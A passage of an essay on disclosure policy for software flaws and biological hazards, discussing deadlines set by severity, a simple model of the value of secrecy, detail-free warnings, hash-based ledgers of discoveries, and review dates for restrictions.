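Project Zero's claim that severity has no effect on discovery is also doubtful. Attackers look for flaws they can use or sell. In the adverts that Bi.Zone studied, 34% of the exploits let an attacker run code remotely and 27% gave an intruder more control of a computer, while only 10% exposed private information. This suggests that more attackers search for the serious kinds. But Bugcrowd saw fewer duplicates for its most severe flaws than for the next tier down, perhaps because those flaws are harder to find or because makers fix them sooner. Severity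 probably affects discovery, but it is unclear in which direction.

A better rule would set the deadline by how easily others can find the flaw. If nine out of ten fresh runs of a discovery system find it, 30 days may be too long. If one run found it and 600 more missed it, 90 days is probably safe. The Zero Day Initiative moved partly in this direction in 2022, when it shortened the deadlines for flaws left by faulty patches. According to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022), makers got 30 days for critical flaws that attackers were likely to use, 60 for serious ones where the old patch gave some protection, and 90 for the rest.

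Deadlines based on severity also need reliable ratings. Claude often rates a flaw critical when outside reviewers rate it only high, but the deadline is 30 days either way. A medium rating adds 15 days, and under its March policy, Anthropic generally deferred to the maintainer's rating. If it still does, a busy maintainer can get the extra time by rating a flaw medium.

### A hazard that nobody can fix

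Disclosure deadlines are meant to give somebody time to make a fix. Some biological hazards have no possible fix, so the people who know about them have to decide whether delaying disclosure does any good by itself.

Delaying a disaster may be worthwhile even if nobody uses the time to prepare for it. If the disaster comes ten years later, people get ten more years of ordinary life. The danger may also pass without anyone working on it. The graphite secret, for example, only had to last until the end of the war. Similarly, a flaw in an old medical device matters less every year as hospitals replace the device. If they replace 15% of the remaining devices each year, only 44% are left after five years. General defences, such as better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks, may also improve, even if the people working on them have never heard of the hazard.

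The opposing argument is that secrecy only postpones the harm if no one develops a defence and the danger never fades. When the hazard eventually comes out, it may do even more harm, because attackers will have had time to get better equipment and better AI. Meanwhile, scientists who might have found a defence don't know that one is needed.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that after publication attackers succeed at a rate of a per year and defenders find a countermeasure at a rate of d per year. The chance that the attackers succeed first is a/(a + d). If people keep the hazard secret for D years, and defenders working privately find a countermeasure at a rate of s per year, this chance is multiplied by exp(−sD), the chance that they haven't found one by then.

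Take a as 2% a year, d as 10% and D as ten years, and assume that the secret holds for all ten. Private work, if there is any, goes at half the open pace, so s is 5%. The table also shows what happens if attackers become three times as likely to succeed after ten years:

| Policy | Chance of harm if attackers don't improve | Chance of harm if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 17% | 23% |
| Tell defenders, publish after ten years | 10% | 23% |
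| Tell nobody, publish after ten years | 17% | 38% |

If attackers don't improve, telling nobody gives the same chance of harm as publishing, but any harm would come ten years later. Both arguments are then right, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much people value those ten years. If attackers do improve, telling nobody is clearly the worst choice. Telling only defenders is at least as good as publishing in both columns, provided defenders work at half the open pace or faster.

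The numbers are invented, and ten years is a long time for a secret to last when discovery systems are improving. They still suggest that a laboratory that keeps a hazard with no known defence secret should also pay someone to look for a defence, because otherwise it is relying on attackers not getting better.

### Warnings without details

A finder can also tell people that a flaw exists without explaining it. Since July 2025 Project Zero has announced each report within a week, giving only the maker, the product, the date and the deadline. Willis (2025) explains that the original maker often has a fix long before the companies that build on its code do, and users stay exposed until those companies pass it on. With early notice, those companies know to expect a fix. For 46 of the 57 fixes on its 2026 list, Project Zero doesn't know when the fix first reached a user's device.

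In iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, Willis says the notices won't help attackers because they contain no technical details. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) is ambivalent about them. There is good reason for unease in 2026, because the public list could help anyone with a discovery system decide where to search. On 3 November, it showed 14 unfixed reports from two days in August for Apple's image codecs, the programs that decode pictures. A notice about Windows reveals very little, but one that names a small open-source library may narrow the search to code that a model can check for a few dollars.

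The benefit of a warning depends on what people can do with it. Phone owners can't do much about a flaw in an image codec. When PHP's maintainers warned that a serious patch was coming, organisations could disconnect their servers. In another case, Java users could switch off one component. If a useful precaution exists, maintainers can recommend it while revealing as little as possible about where the flaw is.

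### Proving what was known, and when

A finder who stays quiet may want to prove later that he knew about the flaw. He can write a description of it and publish the description's hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. When he later publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the hashes match. He should add some random characters to the description before calculating the hash, because otherwise someone could guess the text and test the guess against the hash.

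Anthropic had 7,349 such entries in its public ledger on 2 November. Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainer, the entry shows only the hash and a date. After the report, it also shows the flaw's status and estimated severity. The name of the software stays hidden until the disclosure period ends. Anthropic leaves withdrawn entries visible, so it can't quietly delete its mistakes. But the dates come from its own records and may be earlier than the day it calculated the hash, so outsiders can rely only on the date an entry first appeared publicly.

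Ledgers like this could give a much better measure of rediscovery. At present, a second finder who sees that a flaw is already public usually has no reason to mention having found it too. If several laboratories published a hash of their description of each flaw as soon as they found it, they could later see how often they had found the same flaws, and how far apart in time. They would have to wait until the details were public, because two descriptions of the same flaw give different hashes.

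Suppose one laboratory has recorded 1,000 flaws in a set of programs, another has recorded 800 in the same programs, and 200 are on both lists. The second laboratory has rediscovered 20% of the flaws the first one found. If they searched independently, systems like theirs can find about 4,000 flaws in total (1,000 × 800/200). The real number would be higher, because AI systems tend to find the same easy flaws.

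Outsiders have begun to make such comparisons. VulnCheck checked Anthropic's ledger and found that AISLE had discovered one of the flaws and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. But attackers won't publish hashes, so ledgers can be used to measure how often honest finders discover the same flaws, but not what share of finders are dangerous.

### Restrictions with a review date

If a hazard has to stay secret for years, someone needs to check periodically whether the secrecy still makes sense. The US biosecurity board changed its advice on the flu papers within four months, after seeing revised versions. The scientists who found the supposedly new botulinum toxin withheld its sequence until there was a treatment, a clear condition that included no date for reviewing the decision.

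Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a more formal system for AI safety research, with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for ruling on information hazards. In a pilot study of ten papers in that field, none reported independent verification of its main claim. A panel that restricts a result should arrange for someone independent to verify it, as the botulinum case showed.

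A panel could also set a review date whenever it restricts a finding. If the rate of rediscovery doubles every four months, it is eight times higher after a year, so an annual review could come far too late. At each review, the panel could run the newest discovery systems on the same question, check whether the finding has appeared elsewhere, and ask the defenders what they have done since the last meeting.

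Whoever restricts a discovery also has to decide in advance what happens if the review date passes and nobody acts. For an ordinary software flaw, publication is a sensible default because it pressures the maker to fix the flaw. For a pathogen with no treatment, the restriction should stay in place until the panel meets, because the panel can still release the details late but can't take them back once they are public.
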